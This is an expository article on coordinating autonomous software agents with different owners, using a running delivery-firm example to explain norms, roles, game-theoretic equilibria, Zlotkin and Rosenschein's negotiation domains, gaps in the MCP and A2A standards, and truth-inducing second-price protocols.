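# Coordinating autonomous software agents through rules and roles

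## What it takes to coordinate software agents with different owners

A software agent is a program that perceives its surroundings, chooses actions and carries them out for someone. Such programs trade shares, set prices, route telephone calls and edit code, often interacting with programs that other people own. Coordination means getting their actions to fit together well enough that each agent can finish its own work. An organisation that owns every agent in a system can coordinate them by rewriting them. When the agents have different owners, nobody can rewrite them all, and the problem resembles the one that law, custom and trade address among people. Computer scientists study it in the field of multi-agent systems. Economists have spent much longer studying the human version, which is how order can arise among individuals whose behaviour nobody can fully predict.

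### Two delivery agents in one city

Suppose two rival delivery firms, Heron and Castle, serve the same city. Each runs an agent that plans routes, directs vans and books loading bays. Each firm is its agent's principal, which *MPAC* (Qian, Fang and Li, 2026) defines as the party an agent acts for and is accountable to.

The two agents can exchange messages, and either can refuse a request. In *On agent-based software engineering*, Jennings (2000) uses this ability to refuse to distinguish agents from objects, the ordinary building blocks of modern programs. When one object calls another's public function, the function runs, whereas an agent controls its own behaviour. If Castle's agent asks Heron's to take a parcel across the river, Heron's agent works out whether the detour suits Heron, even if neither designer foresaw the request.

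The city is an open system, meaning that agents from different designers can enter and leave it. A third firm may arrive next week with software that neither Heron nor Castle has seen. In *Governance of Autonomous Agents on the Web*, Kampik, Mansour and colleagues (2022) similarly describe the Web as a place where agents from many developers meet and cannot be centrally controlled.

Heron's dispatcher can tell Heron's agent to deliver parcel 614 to Mill Lane before noon. This is a command, which instructs a particular agent to reach a particular goal. The city council cannot run the streets by command, because it does not know what either firm has to deliver. It can set an abstract rule, such as that no van may stand in a loading bay for more than fifteen minutes. The rule covers every van, including those of firms that do not exist yet, and does not set any van's destination. In *Liberal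 Order for Software Agents?*, Wagner (2000) explains that a command steers an agent towards one outcome, while an abstract rule prohibits some actions and lets the agent choose among the rest. The distinction goes back to the economist Friedrich Hayek, who connected commands with social orders that someone arranges and abstract rules with those that grow.

The fifteen-minute limit is also a norm, because it forbids something a van can still do. Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen (2006), in *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems*, call norms soft constraints for this reason. An agent can decide whether to comply, so the system has to watch for violations and respond to them, for example with a fine. A bay whose barrier opens only for vans with a booking needs no norm against unbooked parking, since an unbooked van cannot get in.

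Last, someone has to allocate the slots at the busiest bays. The firms could create the position of bay steward, with the right to allocate slots and the duty to publish the queue. Heron's agent might hold it this month and Castle's the next. Such a position is a role, because its tasks, rights and duties stay the same when its holder changes.

### One designer or many

Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1996), in *Mechanism design for automated negotiation, and its application to task oriented domains*, distinguish two research programmes by what the designer can do. In distributed problem solving, one body builds all the agents and shapes their preferences, so the designer can impose any behaviour that a researcher shows is good for the system as a whole. In a multi-agent system proper, the agents come from separate designers, and each agent serves its own designer's interests. Nobody can impose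 behaviour on all of them, so a designer can at most arrange parts of the environment to give the agents a reason to behave in the desired way.

A small traffic problem shows how much ownership matters. A company owns all ten delivery robots in a town and wants no two of them to reach the same junction at the same moment. It sends them out one minute apart and programs each robot to spend exactly ten minutes on every street. The robot that left at minute 3 then reaches junctions only at minutes 13, 23, 33 and so on, while the robot that left at minute 4 reaches them only at minutes 14, 24, 34 and so on, so no two arrivals can coincide. The robots need neither negotiation nor a central route planner. A street that could be crossed in one minute now takes ten, but the company has decided to accept the delay, and as the sole owner it needs no one else's agreement.

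"Social laws" are restrictions that a designer builds into agents to keep them out of each other's way. Zlotkin and Rosenschein object that an agent may do better by disobeying these laws even when everyone else obeys. If nine of ten robots follow such laws and the tenth belongs to a rival, the rival can predict exactly where the nine will be and stands to gain by sending its own robot between them at full speed. In Zlotkin and Rosenschein's own example, computers of AT&T and MCI, two competing American telephone carriers, negotiate over sharing message traffic. Each machine is meant to benefit its own company, so any scheme that relies on goodwill will fail.

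An outside observer cannot always tell whether a system's agents have a single designer or separate owners. A single designer may build agents that compete because competition makes the whole system more efficient, and agents with separate owners may share information because they benefit from it. The two kinds of system differ in who has the power to change the agents.

The same gap has appeared among language-model agents, which use a large language model to make decisions. In an example from Qian, Fang and Li, two engineers, Alice and Bob, have coding agents that can both edit the same code. Alice's agent starts to fix a fault in how the program checks expired logins, which requires changes to two files. Meanwhile, Bob's agent starts to remove duplicated code from those two files and a third. The result may be an open conflict, one agent silently overwriting the other's work or, worst,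 a merged version that looks fine but is inconsistent. Alice could decide between the agents if both were hers, but neither engineer has authority over the other's agent. A solution therefore has to come from agreement, a policy both accepted beforehand, or an arbiter both recognise.

Qian and colleagues propose a protocol, a set of public rules for the interaction, under which agents announce changes before making them. In their test, three agents reviewed code in 27 seconds, compared with 132 seconds when a human mediated between them one at a time. Almost all of the time saved came from less waiting. Given that comparison, and because all the agents ran on the same model, Claude, the test is a better measure of delays from waiting than of the effects of conflicting interests.

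Even a sole owner has less power to impose behaviour on language-model agents than on earlier agents. *Agentifying Agentic AI* (Dignum and Dignum, 2025) describes a traveller who asks an agent to book flights to a conference. One time the agent picks flights that fit around the first and last sessions. The next time it books the return for the morning of the last day, because that flight is on sale. The traveller never said that the last day mattered. In a system of many agents, other agents may act on the booking before anyone notices, and somebody then has to find out which of their actions to undo.

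A designer who cannot change the agents themselves can still shape what their environment lets them do, what it lets them see and what it charges them for. The council can install barriers, publish the state of every bay and charge for overstaying. How well this works depends on how open the system is. Boella and colleagues report an analysis by Davidsson and Johansson, who concluded that the more open a society of agents is, the more it must rely on the agents' owners and designers for compliance with norms, whereas in a closed one those who run the environment can control compliance. More control is not always better, because restrictions that stop agents from doing wrong often also limit the useful work they can do. De Vos, Fornara and colleagues, in *Policy Modeling and Reasoning in Sociotechnical Systems*, treat this trade-off between the autonomy of agents and control over them as fundamental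 to the design of any such system.

### Utility, equilibrium and the coordination game

Researchers use concepts from game theory to work out what agents will do under a given set of rules. One is utility, a number that measures how good an outcome is by an agent's standards. An agent that maximises utility need not be selfish, because its standards can include the welfare of others. Utilities cannot be compared between agents. Multiplying all of Heron's utilities by a thousand would describe the same preferences but could change which outcome has the highest total. Adding up utilities is therefore an unreliable way to find the best outcome for everyone.

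Pareto optimality does not require adding up different agents' utilities. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no other outcome would make some agent better off without making another worse off. Several outcomes can pass this test, and it does not choose between them. It does identify waste, because when an outcome fails, at least one agent could gain without making any other worse off.

Heron and Castle each pick up some parcels that the other could deliver more cheaply. Their vans can meet once a day to swap them, at either the railway station or the harbour. The station is more convenient for both. Each agent has to choose a place without knowing the other's choice. In each cell below, the first number is Heron's utility and the second is Castle's.

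| | Castle goes to the station | Castle goes to the harbour |
|---|---|---|
| **Heron goes to the station** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **Heron goes to the harbour** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no agent can gain by changing its own choice alone. This game has two equilibria. Both vans can go to the station, where an agent that switched alone would drop from 3 to 0, or both can go to the harbour, where it would drop from 2 to 0. That makes it a coordination game, which the CORE Econ textbook unit *Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* defines as a game with two Nash equilibria, one of which may be better for everyone. Only meeting at the station is Pareto optimal, but two agents that have always met at the harbour will keep meeting there, since neither can move the meeting by itself. In other coordination games the agents need to make opposite choices,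 as when two vans want the same bay and either can come in the morning or the afternoon.

A trustworthy announcement is enough to solve the parcel problem. Once each agent expects the other to be at the station, going there is in its own interest, so nobody has to enforce anything.

Double parking is a harder problem. Suppose each firm gets 3 if both keep their vans to the bays, and 2 if both double-park and clog the street. If only one double-parks, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. Heron does better by double-parking whatever Castle does, since it gets 4 instead of 3 or 2 instead of 1, and the same is true for Castle. In the only equilibrium, both firms double-park and get 2, although both would prefer 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma. An announcement does not help, because an agent that believes its rival will keep to the bays still gains by double-parking. A fine that is certain and worth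 more than 1 makes keeping to the bays the better choice whatever the other firm does, and the council can impose it without changing either firm's code.

### Five kinds of harm

Wagner's paper is concerned that complex software is hard to predict. He cites SAGE, the American air-defence system of the 1950s, whose behaviour nobody could describe more briefly than by running it and watching. Once such software is used outside the laboratory, its unexpected behaviour becomes a problem for society, and Wagner sorts this behaviour into five kinds. The examples here continue the story of the two firms.

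| Kind | What goes wrong | In the city |
|---|---|---|
| Bug | Errors in the program make it behave otherwise than designed. | Heron's agent misreads 12:30 as 00:30 and sends a van at night. |
| Design bug | The code follows the design, but the design contains a mistake. | Heron's designers forgot that some bays close on market days. |
| Virus | A program works as designed and alters other people's programs or data. | A hostile program scrambles Castle's address list. |
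| Devil | A program leaves other programs alone but deliberately steals, alters or spreads data whose meaning it can interpret. | An agent copies Heron's customer list for a competitor. |
| Emergent problem | Every program works as designed and infringes nobody's rights, yet their combined effect is harmful. | Every agent sees that the bridge is clear at ten o'clock, and by ten past it is jammed. |

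Harm from a bug, a design bug, a virus or a devil can be traced to a particular program. Its owner can correct it or, if the owner is the culprit, others can shut it out, and the harm from that program stops. No single program is at fault for the jam on the bridge. Heron's agent read the traffic data correctly and chose the fastest route. If Heron reprograms it to avoid the bridge, the bridge will look clear again and other firms' vans will fill the space, so Heron will lose time without clearing the jam.

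*In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) takes a real example from a study of high-frequency share trading by Budish and colleagues. Trading firms compete to react first to price changes, because the fastest firm captures the profit. A dedicated cable cut the round-trip time between Chicago and New York from 16 to 13 milliseconds, and microwave links soon made the cable obsolete by cutting the time to 8.5. Each investment raised the speed needed to win the profit opportunities but did not eliminate them. None of the trading programs is faulty, but a firm that slowed its own down would lose its profits to the others, which would keep racing. The equilibrium is like the one in the double-parking problem, and here it leaves every firm paying for speed.

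Budish and colleagues blame the market's design, in which trading runs continuously and the first order to arrive wins. If the exchange collected orders over short intervals and settled each batch at once, a lead of a few milliseconds would be worth little, and by their analysis the race would end. This fits Wagner's advice for emergent problems, which is to stop looking for a program to blame and adjust the few general rules that apply to everyone, considering how the whole system behaves.

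The advice assumes that somebody has the authority to change those rules. An exchange can set the rules for its own market and a council can set them for its bridges, but Alice and Bob would first have to agree on who decides. Wagner also concedes that unpredictable behaviour by individual agents can combine to make the whole system unstable, and that shared resources deteriorate when nobody can exclude those who overuse them.

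### From distributed AI to language-model agents

Research on these questions took shape in the 1980s as distributed artificial intelligence, and much of the early work assumed either one designer or agents without real conflicts. In Smith's contract net, for instance, one computer announced a task, others bid for it, and the winner could pass parts of it on in the same way. During the 1990s Moses, Shoham and Tennenholtz proposed social laws for artificial agents, while Zlotkin and Rosenschein used game theory to design negotiation between machines with separate owners. Researchers on normative multi-agent systems then brought in sociology and deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission; Boella and colleagues organised a symposium on the subject in 2005. Engineers also built software to put these ideas into practice, and *Institutional AI* (2026) singles out ISLANDER, a tool for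 specifying an institution's rules and roles, and AMELI, which enforces them while the agents run. Older agents worked from beliefs, goals and plans that a programmer had written out, as Bădică, Bădică and colleagues point out in *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025), whereas agents built on language models draw their behaviour from the model's training and from instructions in ordinary language. In November 2025 Dignum and Dignum still judged that systems of these newer agents had no model of norms or roles and rarely used incentives to align their members. That judgement was soon out of date. The protocol for Alice and Bob's problem appeared in April 2026, and by October *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) could cite a group of studies in which assigned roles and fixed protocols improved coordination that the models did not manage unaided. Anagnou and Salge cite other experiments in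 which language models were given no rules and settled on shared conventions without central coordination, and add that researchers still have no agreed way to study norms that arise like this.

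## How an interaction domain is defined

Before designing rules for Heron's and Castle's agents, designers need to define the interaction domain, which is a formal description of the environment the agents share. It states what counts as a goal, which operations the agents can carry out and what those operations cost. In this example, the domain includes the city's streets, the vans and the cost of driving a kilometre. A particular meeting of agents within the domain is called an encounter, and this morning's parcels are part of one.

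In Zlotkin and Rosenschein's approach, designers settle the domain before the protocol, because a protocol that leads to good agreements in one domain can lead to bad ones in another. The protocol fixes the kinds of deal the agents may make and the order of offers and counter-offers. Each designer then picks a strategy. In chess, the protocol would be the rules for moving the pieces, and the strategy would be a player's way of choosing a move.

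Zlotkin and Rosenschein sort domains into three classes, each containing the one before it. In a task oriented domain, agents have separate jobs and cannot interfere with each other. In a state oriented domain, actions have side effects, so one agent can spoil another's plans or accidentally help it. A worth oriented domain also allows an agent to be partly satisfied.

### Task oriented domains

A task-oriented domain is a triple (T, A, c). T is the set of all possible tasks, and A is the list of agents. The cost function c assigns to each finite set of tasks X the cost c(X) for a single agent to carry out all of them. The empty set has cost zero, and adding a task to a set never lowers its cost. An encounter gives each agent *i* a finite set of tasks Tᵢ as its goal.

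The cost function does not depend on what other agents do. Heron's agent can always finish its own list at cost c(T₁), whatever Castle's agent does. It never has to wait for a road or a parking space, and it never finds that Castle's agent has already done one of its jobs. Agents can help each other only by agreeing to exchange tasks.

The standard example is the postmen domain. Each agent starts at the post office with a sack of letters, visits every address on them and returns. Letters weigh nothing, mailboxes never fill up and only the distance travelled counts. The agents can exchange letters without penalty before they set out.

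Suppose Heron and Castle load their vans at the same depot, and both have parcels for a mill 3 kilometres to the north and for the harbour 2 kilometres to the south. Working alone, each firm would drive 6 kilometres to the mill and back and 4 to the harbour and back, for a total of 10. If Heron takes all the parcels for the mill and Castle takes all those for the harbour, Heron drives 6 kilometres and Castle drives 4.

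Such an arrangement is a deal. Formally, a deal is a pair of task sets (D₁, D₂) that together cover every task the two agents started with. An agent's utility from a deal is the cost of doing its original tasks alone minus the cost of the tasks the deal gives it:

Utilityᵢ = c(Tᵢ) − c(Dᵢ)

Heron's utility from the split is 10 − 6 = 4, and Castle's is 10 − 4 = 6. If the agents fail to agree, each delivers its own parcels. Zlotkin and Rosenschein call this default the conflict deal, and it gives both agents a utility of zero.

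A deal is individually rational if it gives no agent a negative utility, since an agent offered less than zero would do better to refuse and carry out its own tasks. The deals that are both individually rational and Pareto optimal make up the negotiation set. In the depot example there are nine ways to cover the two destinations, counting wasteful ones in which both vans visit the same place. Four of them are in the negotiation set:

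| Heron delivers to | Castle delivers to | Heron's utility | Castle's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mill | Harbour | 4 | 6 |
| Harbour | Mill | 6 | 4 |
| Both | Neither | 0 | 10 |
| Neither | Both | 10 | 0 |

Each of the four deals saves 10 kilometres in total, and the agents disagree only about how to divide the saving. The negotiation set excludes wasteful deals, and the protocol determines the split. A protocol could also allow mixed deals, in which the agents toss a coin to decide who gets which set of tasks. Tossing a fair coin to choose between the deals in the first two rows would give each firm an expected utility of 5.

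In a task oriented domain, the negotiation set is never empty. The conflict deal is individually rational, so either it is Pareto optimal or some other deal improves on it for one agent without hurting the other. At worst, each agent does its own tasks and is no worse off than if the two had never met.

Database queries fit the same pattern as deliveries. In Zlotkin and Rosenschein's database domain, one agent wants the records of all female employees earning over $50,000 a year, and another wants those of all female employees with more than three children. Both searches begin by extracting the records of female employees, so one agent can run that step and share the result, leaving the other less to do. The cost of a set of queries is the smallest number of database operations that will answer them. A query does not use up the data, so neither agent can harm the other by going first.

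### State oriented domains

The delivery problem no longer belongs to this class once storage runs short. Zlotkin and Rosenschein's *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains* describes a version in which trucks hold at most five containers and each warehouse has a limited capacity. If Heron fills the last space in a warehouse, Castle cannot unload there without waiting or paying to make room, so the cost of Castle's job depends on what Heron has done.

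Such situations can't be described by a list of tasks alone. A state oriented domain is a tuple (S, A, J, c), where S is the set of possible states of the world and A is again the list of agents. J is the set of joint plans, each of which specifies what every agent does and takes the world from one state to another. The function c gives the cost of each agent's part in a joint plan, and an agent with nothing to do has a cost of zero. Zlotkin and Rosenschein call each part a role, though it lasts only as long as the plan and has none of the rights and duties of a position such as bay steward.

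An encounter consists of an initial state and a goal for each agent. A goal is the set of final states the agent would accept. For example, a person's goal of getting to work includes every state in which they are at work, wherever the car ends up.

Zlotkin and Rosenschein use a couple with one car to show harmful and helpful side effects, neither of which can occur in a task oriented domain. On a weekday the husband and wife work in different places. Driving to work is the best plan for either of them alone, but whoever takes the car deprives the other of it. They can both get to work if he drops her off first, though this makes his trip longer. At the weekend he wants to do carpentry in the garage, where the car is parked, and she wants to drive to a baseball game. When she leaves, she clears the garage for him without meaning to.

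The definition excludes goals that do not specify a fixed set of states. For example, an agent cannot have the goal of making the other agent fail, whatever the other wants. Once the other agent's goal is known, however, the agent can aim for the set of states in which that goal is unmet. Goals also cannot be partly achieved.

Most of the theory's examples come from the slotted blocks world, a table with a limited set of numbered slots. Blocks stand in the slots, singly or in stacks. An agent can pick up the top block of a stack or put down the block it is holding, and it can hold only one block at a time. Each pick-up or put-down has a cost of 1.

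The white block is in slot 1, the black block is in slot 2, and slot 3 is empty. The first agent wants the white block alone in slot 2, and the second wants the black block alone in slot 1. Either agent acting alone would need four operations, because it would first have to move the other block to slot 3. Together, they need only two operations each, because each agent lifts one block and puts it down where the other block was. Each agent has a utility of 4 − 2 = 2, so both benefit from the other's presence.

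### When two agents can agree

In a state oriented domain, a deal that achieves both agents' goals is a joint plan leading to a state both accept. The agents may also agree to draw lots for the parts of the plan. Zlotkin and Rosenschein show why with an example in which two different final states would satisfy both agents. Reaching the first takes one part that costs 6 and another that costs 3, while reaching the second takes two parts that cost 5 each. If the agents draw lots with even odds for the parts of the first plan, each has an expected cost of 4.5, which is less than the 5 each would bear under the second.

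The first plan costs 9 in total and the second costs 10, although the second looks fairer. If the agents choose the first plan and toss a fair coin for the parts, each has an expected cost of (6 + 3) / 2 = 4.5, which both prefer to a certain cost of 5. The coin toss makes the division of labour fair in advance, although one agent will end up doing twice as much as the other.

This solution depends on several of the theory's assumptions. An agent must care only about its expected utility, so that it would take a 51% chance of $100 over a certain $50. It must also be able to play either part at the same cost as the other agent. If Heron has vans and Castle has only bicycles, they cannot swap parts after the toss. Commitments must also be binding, because the loser has to carry out the expensive part even though it would rather back out of the deal.

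Lotteries cannot resolve every encounter. Suppose the white block is again in slot 1 and the black block in slot 2, but slot 3 holds a stack of two grey blocks. The first agent wants the white block in slot 2, on top of another block. The second wants the black block in slot 1, also on top of another block. Acting alone, each agent would need only two operations. The first agent would put the white block on the black one, and the second agent would put the black block on the white one.

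Those two plans cannot both succeed, since each uses the other agent's block as a base. The goals are still compatible, because the grey blocks can serve as bases instead. But then all four blocks have to move, which takes at least eight operations, a pick-up and a put-down for each block. In the best plan, one agent holds the white block while the other puts a grey block in slot 1, the black block on top of it and the second grey block in slot 2. The first agent then puts the white block down. The first agent performs 2 operations and the other performs 6. If a fair coin decides who takes which part, each agent expects to perform 4, twice what it would need to achieve its goal alone. Changing the odds doesn't help, because the two expected numbers always add up to 8 and neither agent would accept more than 2. The agents therefore have no individually rational deal, even though their goals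 are compatible and a workable plan exists.

Zlotkin and Rosenschein's first theorem states exactly when a deal exists. Write a₁ and a₂ for what the two agents would pay to achieve their goals alone, and j₁ and j₂ for the costs of the two parts in a joint plan. The negotiation set is non-empty if and only if some joint plan achieves both goals and meets two conditions:

- the sum condition: a₁ + a₂ ≥ j₁ + j₂
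- the min condition: the smaller of a₁ and a₂ ≥ the smaller of j₁ and j₂

Both conditions are necessary. The agents' expected costs add up to j₁ + j₂ however they weight the coin, so if that total exceeds a₁ + a₂, at least one agent has a higher expected cost than it would alone, as happens with the grey blocks. The min condition is necessary because each agent's expected cost is a weighted average of the costs of the two parts, so it cannot be lower than the smaller of them. Suppose working alone would cost Heron 2 and Castle 10, and a joint plan has parts costing 3 and 5. The plan would save 4 overall, but even the smaller part would cost Heron more than working alone. A payment of 2 from Castle would solve the problem, but the theory assumes that agents have no money or other direct means of transferring utility.

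The conditions are also sufficient, because a deal can be built from any joint plan that meets them. The agent with the lower cost of acting alone takes the lower-cost part of the plan. By the min condition, this part costs it no more than acting alone. If the same is true of the other agent and the higher-cost part, both can accept the deal. Otherwise, the first agent takes the higher-cost part with a probability that makes its expected cost equal to its cost of acting alone. The other agent's expected cost is then the rest of the total, which by the sum condition is no more than its own cost of acting alone. Choosing the lowest-cost joint plan that meets both conditions also makes the deal Pareto optimal.

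The theorem covers two agents that know each other's goals and costs. Zlotkin and Rosenschein also treat each negotiation as isolated, so neither agent can promise a later favour or has a reputation to protect. Heron and Castle meet every day, so they could reach agreements that the theorem excludes. Heron might take a part today that costs it more than acting alone, if it could rely on Castle to do the same tomorrow.

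### Compromise and conflict

The grey-block agents would refuse every joint plan because each compares it with having the table to itself, even though they share the table. If they fail to agree, the world stays as it is and neither achieves its goal, so an agent might sensibly accept a cost above 2.

Zlotkin and Rosenschein therefore introduce the worth of a goal, which is the highest cost an agent will accept to achieve it. An agent's utility is then the worth of its goal minus the expected cost of its part. The theorem still holds when worths replace the costs of acting alone.

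Suppose achieving its goal is worth 3 to the first agent and 6 to the second. The total worth is 9 and the joint plan costs 8, so there is 1 unit of utility to share. To share it equally, the agents weight the lottery so that the first gets the part that costs 2 with probability 7/8 and the part that costs 6 with probability 1/8. Its expected cost is 2 × 7/8 + 6 × 1/8 = 2.5, which leaves it a utility of 0.5. The second agent has an expected cost of 5.5 and is also left with 0.5. Each agent's cost would have been 2 alone, yet the one that cares more about its goal expects to do more than twice as much work as the other. An agent could therefore gain by pretending to care less, a problem the protocol has to deal with.

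Zlotkin and Rosenschein call an encounter cooperative for an agent if it prefers the deal to being alone in the world. They call it a compromise if the agent would rather be alone but prefers the deal to no deal. The same encounter can be cooperative for one agent and a compromise for the other. If no individually rational deal exists, the encounter is a conflict. In a task oriented domain, every encounter is cooperative for both agents.

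Small changes to the goals in the slotted blocks world are enough to produce all three:

| First agent's goal | Second agent's goal | Cost to each alone | Cost of the two parts | Type of encounter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White block alone in slot 2 | Black block alone in slot 1 | 4 | 2 and 2 | Cooperative |
| White block in slot 2, on any block | Black block in slot 1, on any block | 2 | 2 and 6 | Compromise, if the worths are high enough |
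| White block on the black block in slot 2 | Black block on the white block in slot 1 | 2 | No plan achieves both | Conflict |

Agents whose goals conflict can still cooperate on the parts they share. In another of Zlotkin and Rosenschein's examples, one agent wants a block moved from slot 2 to slot 3, and the other wants the same block in slot 1. Both also want the two blocks stacked in slot 4 swapped. Each agent values its complete goal at 12 and would incur a cost of 10 to achieve it alone.

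The agents could toss a coin immediately and let the winner pursue its goal. The winner would have a utility of 12 − 10 = 2 and the loser would have 0, for an expected utility of 1. They do better to reverse the stack first, which costs them 2 each when they work together, and only then toss the coin. The winner pays 2 more to move the disputed block and ends with 12 − 2 − 2 = 8. The loser has spent 2 for nothing and ends with −2. The average is 3. (The paper gives 4 here, which leaves out the loser's wasted work, but its general formula gives 3.)

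Zlotkin and Rosenschein call this a semi-cooperative deal. It consists of an intermediate state, a joint plan for reaching it and the weighting of the coin toss that follows. If each agent's goal is worth at least what it would cost that agent to achieve alone, an acceptable deal of this type always exists, since the agents can at least toss the coin straight away.

Such a deal can even be better than one that satisfies both agents completely. Zlotkin and Rosenschein combine five copies of the grey-block problem with two stacks that both agents want reversed. Each agent would need 26 operations to achieve its goal alone, and the goal is worth 26 to it. A joint plan that achieves everything takes an average of 24 operations per agent, giving each a utility of 2. The agents could instead reverse the two stacks together, using 4 operations each, and toss a coin for the rest. The winner completes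 its own goal with 10 more operations and has a utility of 12, while the loser has −4. The average is 4, twice what each agent gets from the plan that satisfies both. The agents gain because they avoid the five compromises, which take many operations. They would not take this gamble if their goals were worth much more than 26, because the loser would give up too much.

### Worth oriented domains

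In that last deal, the loser achieves part of its goal by reversing both stacks, but it gets no credit for this. In a state oriented domain, a state is either a success or worth nothing.

A worth oriented domain replaces the set of acceptable states with a worth function, which assigns every possible final state a value for each agent. Any state oriented domain can be rewritten in this form by giving each goal state the full worth of the goal and every other state zero, but worth oriented domains also allow all the values in between.

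The usual illustration is the tile world, a grid on which agents push tiles into holes while avoiding obstacles. Filling a hole has a value for one or both agents. Suppose two holes have value only for the first agent and two others only for the second, and each agent values its holes at 5 and 2. There are just two tiles, and moving them takes almost no effort.

If each agent's goal were to have both its holes filled, the agents would be in conflict. Settling it with a fair coin toss would give each a 50% chance of 7, or 3.5 on average. With a worth function, they can agree to fill each agent's more valuable hole, so both get 5 for certain, though neither reaches its favourite state.

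*Compromise in negotiation* (1996) develops this approach for domains that are not inherently cooperative. It proposes a form of agreement called a multi-plan deal, which lets agents bargain at the same time over how far each will be satisfied and over the joint plan that will achieve this. The ability to compromise often gives the agents a better deal than they could reach with fixed goals.

Someone has to specify how good every state is for each agent, which is more demanding than the list of parcels that was enough for the postmen. The conference traveller's agent had no such specification. The theory also assumes that designers can convert their agents' utilities into common units, which is harder when one agent's utility depends on fuel and the other's on annoyed customers than when both depend on kilometres.

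### What current communication standards leave out

Agents built on language models increasingly connect through published standards, two of which are especially prominent. The Model Context Protocol (2026) connects an agent to tools and data, and developers download its main software kits almost half a billion times a month. Agent2Agent, or A2A, connects agents to one another. According to Ghumare's *A2A v1.0* (2026), Google first released A2A in April 2025, version 1.0 was frozen in March 2026, and more than 150 organisations support it.

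Both new standards are protocols in the network engineer's sense, which covers the structure of messages. Zlotkin and Rosenschein use "protocol" to mean the rules by which agents reach agreements, and they assume that the agents can already communicate. The new standards provide much of that ability to communicate. They also cover some elements of a domain definition more than others.

Operations are the best covered. A server that offers tools under the Model Context Protocol describes each one with a title, a description and a schema, which is a formal statement of the inputs the tool accepts. The server can also provide a schema for the output. If the city council offered a tool for booking loading bays, Heron's agent could learn from the schema that the tool needs a van number and a time, then call it correctly even if nobody at Heron had seen it before.

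The Model Context Protocol describes a tool's side effects only roughly. Its optional annotations indicate whether a tool only reads data, whether it is destructive, whether repeating a call has any further effect, and whether the tool reaches beyond its local environment. These annotations are hints about the tool itself and don't cover other agents' plans. Booking the last free bay destroys no data, but it may disrupt Castle's plans for the morning. In a state oriented domain, the joint plans and the states they lead to would show that effect.

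The standard has no shared description of world states either. Since July 2026 each request has carried everything the server needs to interpret it, and the protocol keeps no session between calls. An application can still keep its own records. The council's server would record which bays were taken, in whatever format the council chose.

A2A comes closer to the case of Heron and Castle because it covers one agent handing work to another. Each agent publishes a card with its identity, skills, addresses and means of authentication. Google Cloud's *AgentCard*, a shortened version, requires a description in ordinary text of what the agent can do. Another agent can then send it a message with a request. The basic unit of work is a task, which has its own identifier and a defined life cycle. A task may be submitted, in progress or on hold until the client supplies more information or authorisation.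 Ghumare lists its final states as completed, failed, cancelled and rejected.

Heron's agent could use all this to find Castle's, ask it to take a parcel across the river, and then either follow the job until the parcel arrived or learn that Castle's agent had refused. But an A2A task records one piece of work, whereas T in a task oriented domain is the set of everything the agents might have to do, with a cost for every combination. Neither the card nor the task record includes how far out of its way Castle's van would have to go, or what else Castle has to deliver that day. Without that information, neither agent can calculate a utility or tell whether a better division of the parcels exists.

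| Part of a domain definition | Model Context Protocol | A2A |
|---|---|---|
| Who the agents are | Client identity in each request | Agent card |
| What they can do | Tools with formal input schemas | Skills, described largely in words |
| Goals | Undefined | The work requested, but not what else either agent wants |
| World states and side effects | Optional hints about a tool's behaviour | Status of the requested task only |
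| Costs | Undefined | Undefined |
| Which deals are possible | Undefined | Undefined |
| What happens without a deal | Undefined | The task can be rejected, with no default division of the work |

*A survey of agent interoperability protocols* (2025) lists negotiation between agents among A2A's strengths, but according to Ghumare, the fixed rules in version 1.0 settle how the agents connect. The card lists the available interfaces in order of preference, and the client takes the first one it can use. Agents can also haggle over parcels in their messages, since a message can contain any text. But the standard has no common test of whether an offer is complete, whether it leaves either side worse off, or what follows if they reach no agreement.

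Costs can come up in a conversation in the same informal way. The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol lets a tool pause mid-call to ask the user for confirmation. The database company Supabase plans to use this to have customers approve the cost of a new project before its tool creates one. This protects customers from unexpected bills, but it does not give two agents a cost function for comparing ways to divide their work.

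A further obstacle is A2A's deliberate principle of opaque execution, under which agents work together using declared capabilities and exchanged information, without revealing their plans or tools. Rival firms would be unlikely to use A2A otherwise. But the conditions for a deal involve what each agent would pay alone, and Heron can see Castle's costs only if Castle's agent declares them. That declaration may be false, so any protocol built on A2A has to give agents a reason to be honest.

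Firms could add the missing parts themselves, because both standards allow extensions. An extension for parcel delivery might define an address list, a distance table and a rule for what each van does if talks fail. One for coding agents such as Alice's and Bob's would need different contents, because two edits to the same file can interfere with each other, unlike deliveries in the postmen domain. Chopra's *Norms and declarative protocols ↦ Multiagentic AI* contrasts formal protocols written for a particular application with the natural language and fixed communication models of current agentic AI. The natural-language approach lets an agent contact a stranger about almost anything. A formal description of the parcel business would let Heron's and Castle's agents work out whether a swap was worth making before either van left the depot.

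## How a domain's protocol can make honesty pay

Castle's agent may lie about its costs if lying gets it a better deal. The protocol's designers cannot reprogram the agent, but they can choose public rules under which lying brings no gain. A firm acting purely in its own interest will then build an honest agent.

Suppose a telephone asks three carriers for bids whenever its owner makes a long-distance call, and gives the call to the lowest bidder. MCI could carry the call for 18 cents a minute at an acceptable profit, AT&T for 20 and Sprint for 23. If the telephone pays the winner its own bid, MCI has a reason to ask for more than 18. It may guess that no rival will go below 22, and bid 21. If AT&T then bids 20, MCI loses a call it could have carried more cheaply than anyone else. The carriers will also spend money on modelling each other's bids instead of on cutting their costs.

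If the telephone instead pays the winner the second-lowest bid, and all three carriers bid their true minimums, MCI wins with 18 cents and receives 20. A bid of 19 would still earn it 20, and a bid of 21 would lose it the call. A bid below 18 would matter only if a rival also bid below 18, and then MCI would win a call that paid less than its minimum. A carrier's bid affects whether it wins but not how much it receives, so its best bid is its true minimum, whatever the others do. The customer pays 20 cents instead of 18, but MCI had little reason to bid 18 under the first rule.

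Zlotkin and Rosenschein judge protocols by five attributes. The second-price rule has all of them, and the first rule has only two:

| Attribute | What it requires | Winner receives its own bid | Winner receives the second-lowest bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | The outcome wastes nothing, so it is at least Pareto optimal | No | Yes |
| Stability | No designer gains by switching to another strategy | No | Yes |
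| Simplicity | Agents need little computation or communication | No | Yes |
| Distribution | The rules need no central decision-maker | Yes | Yes |
| Symmetry | No agent gets special treatment for an irrelevant reason, such as who made it | Yes | Yes |

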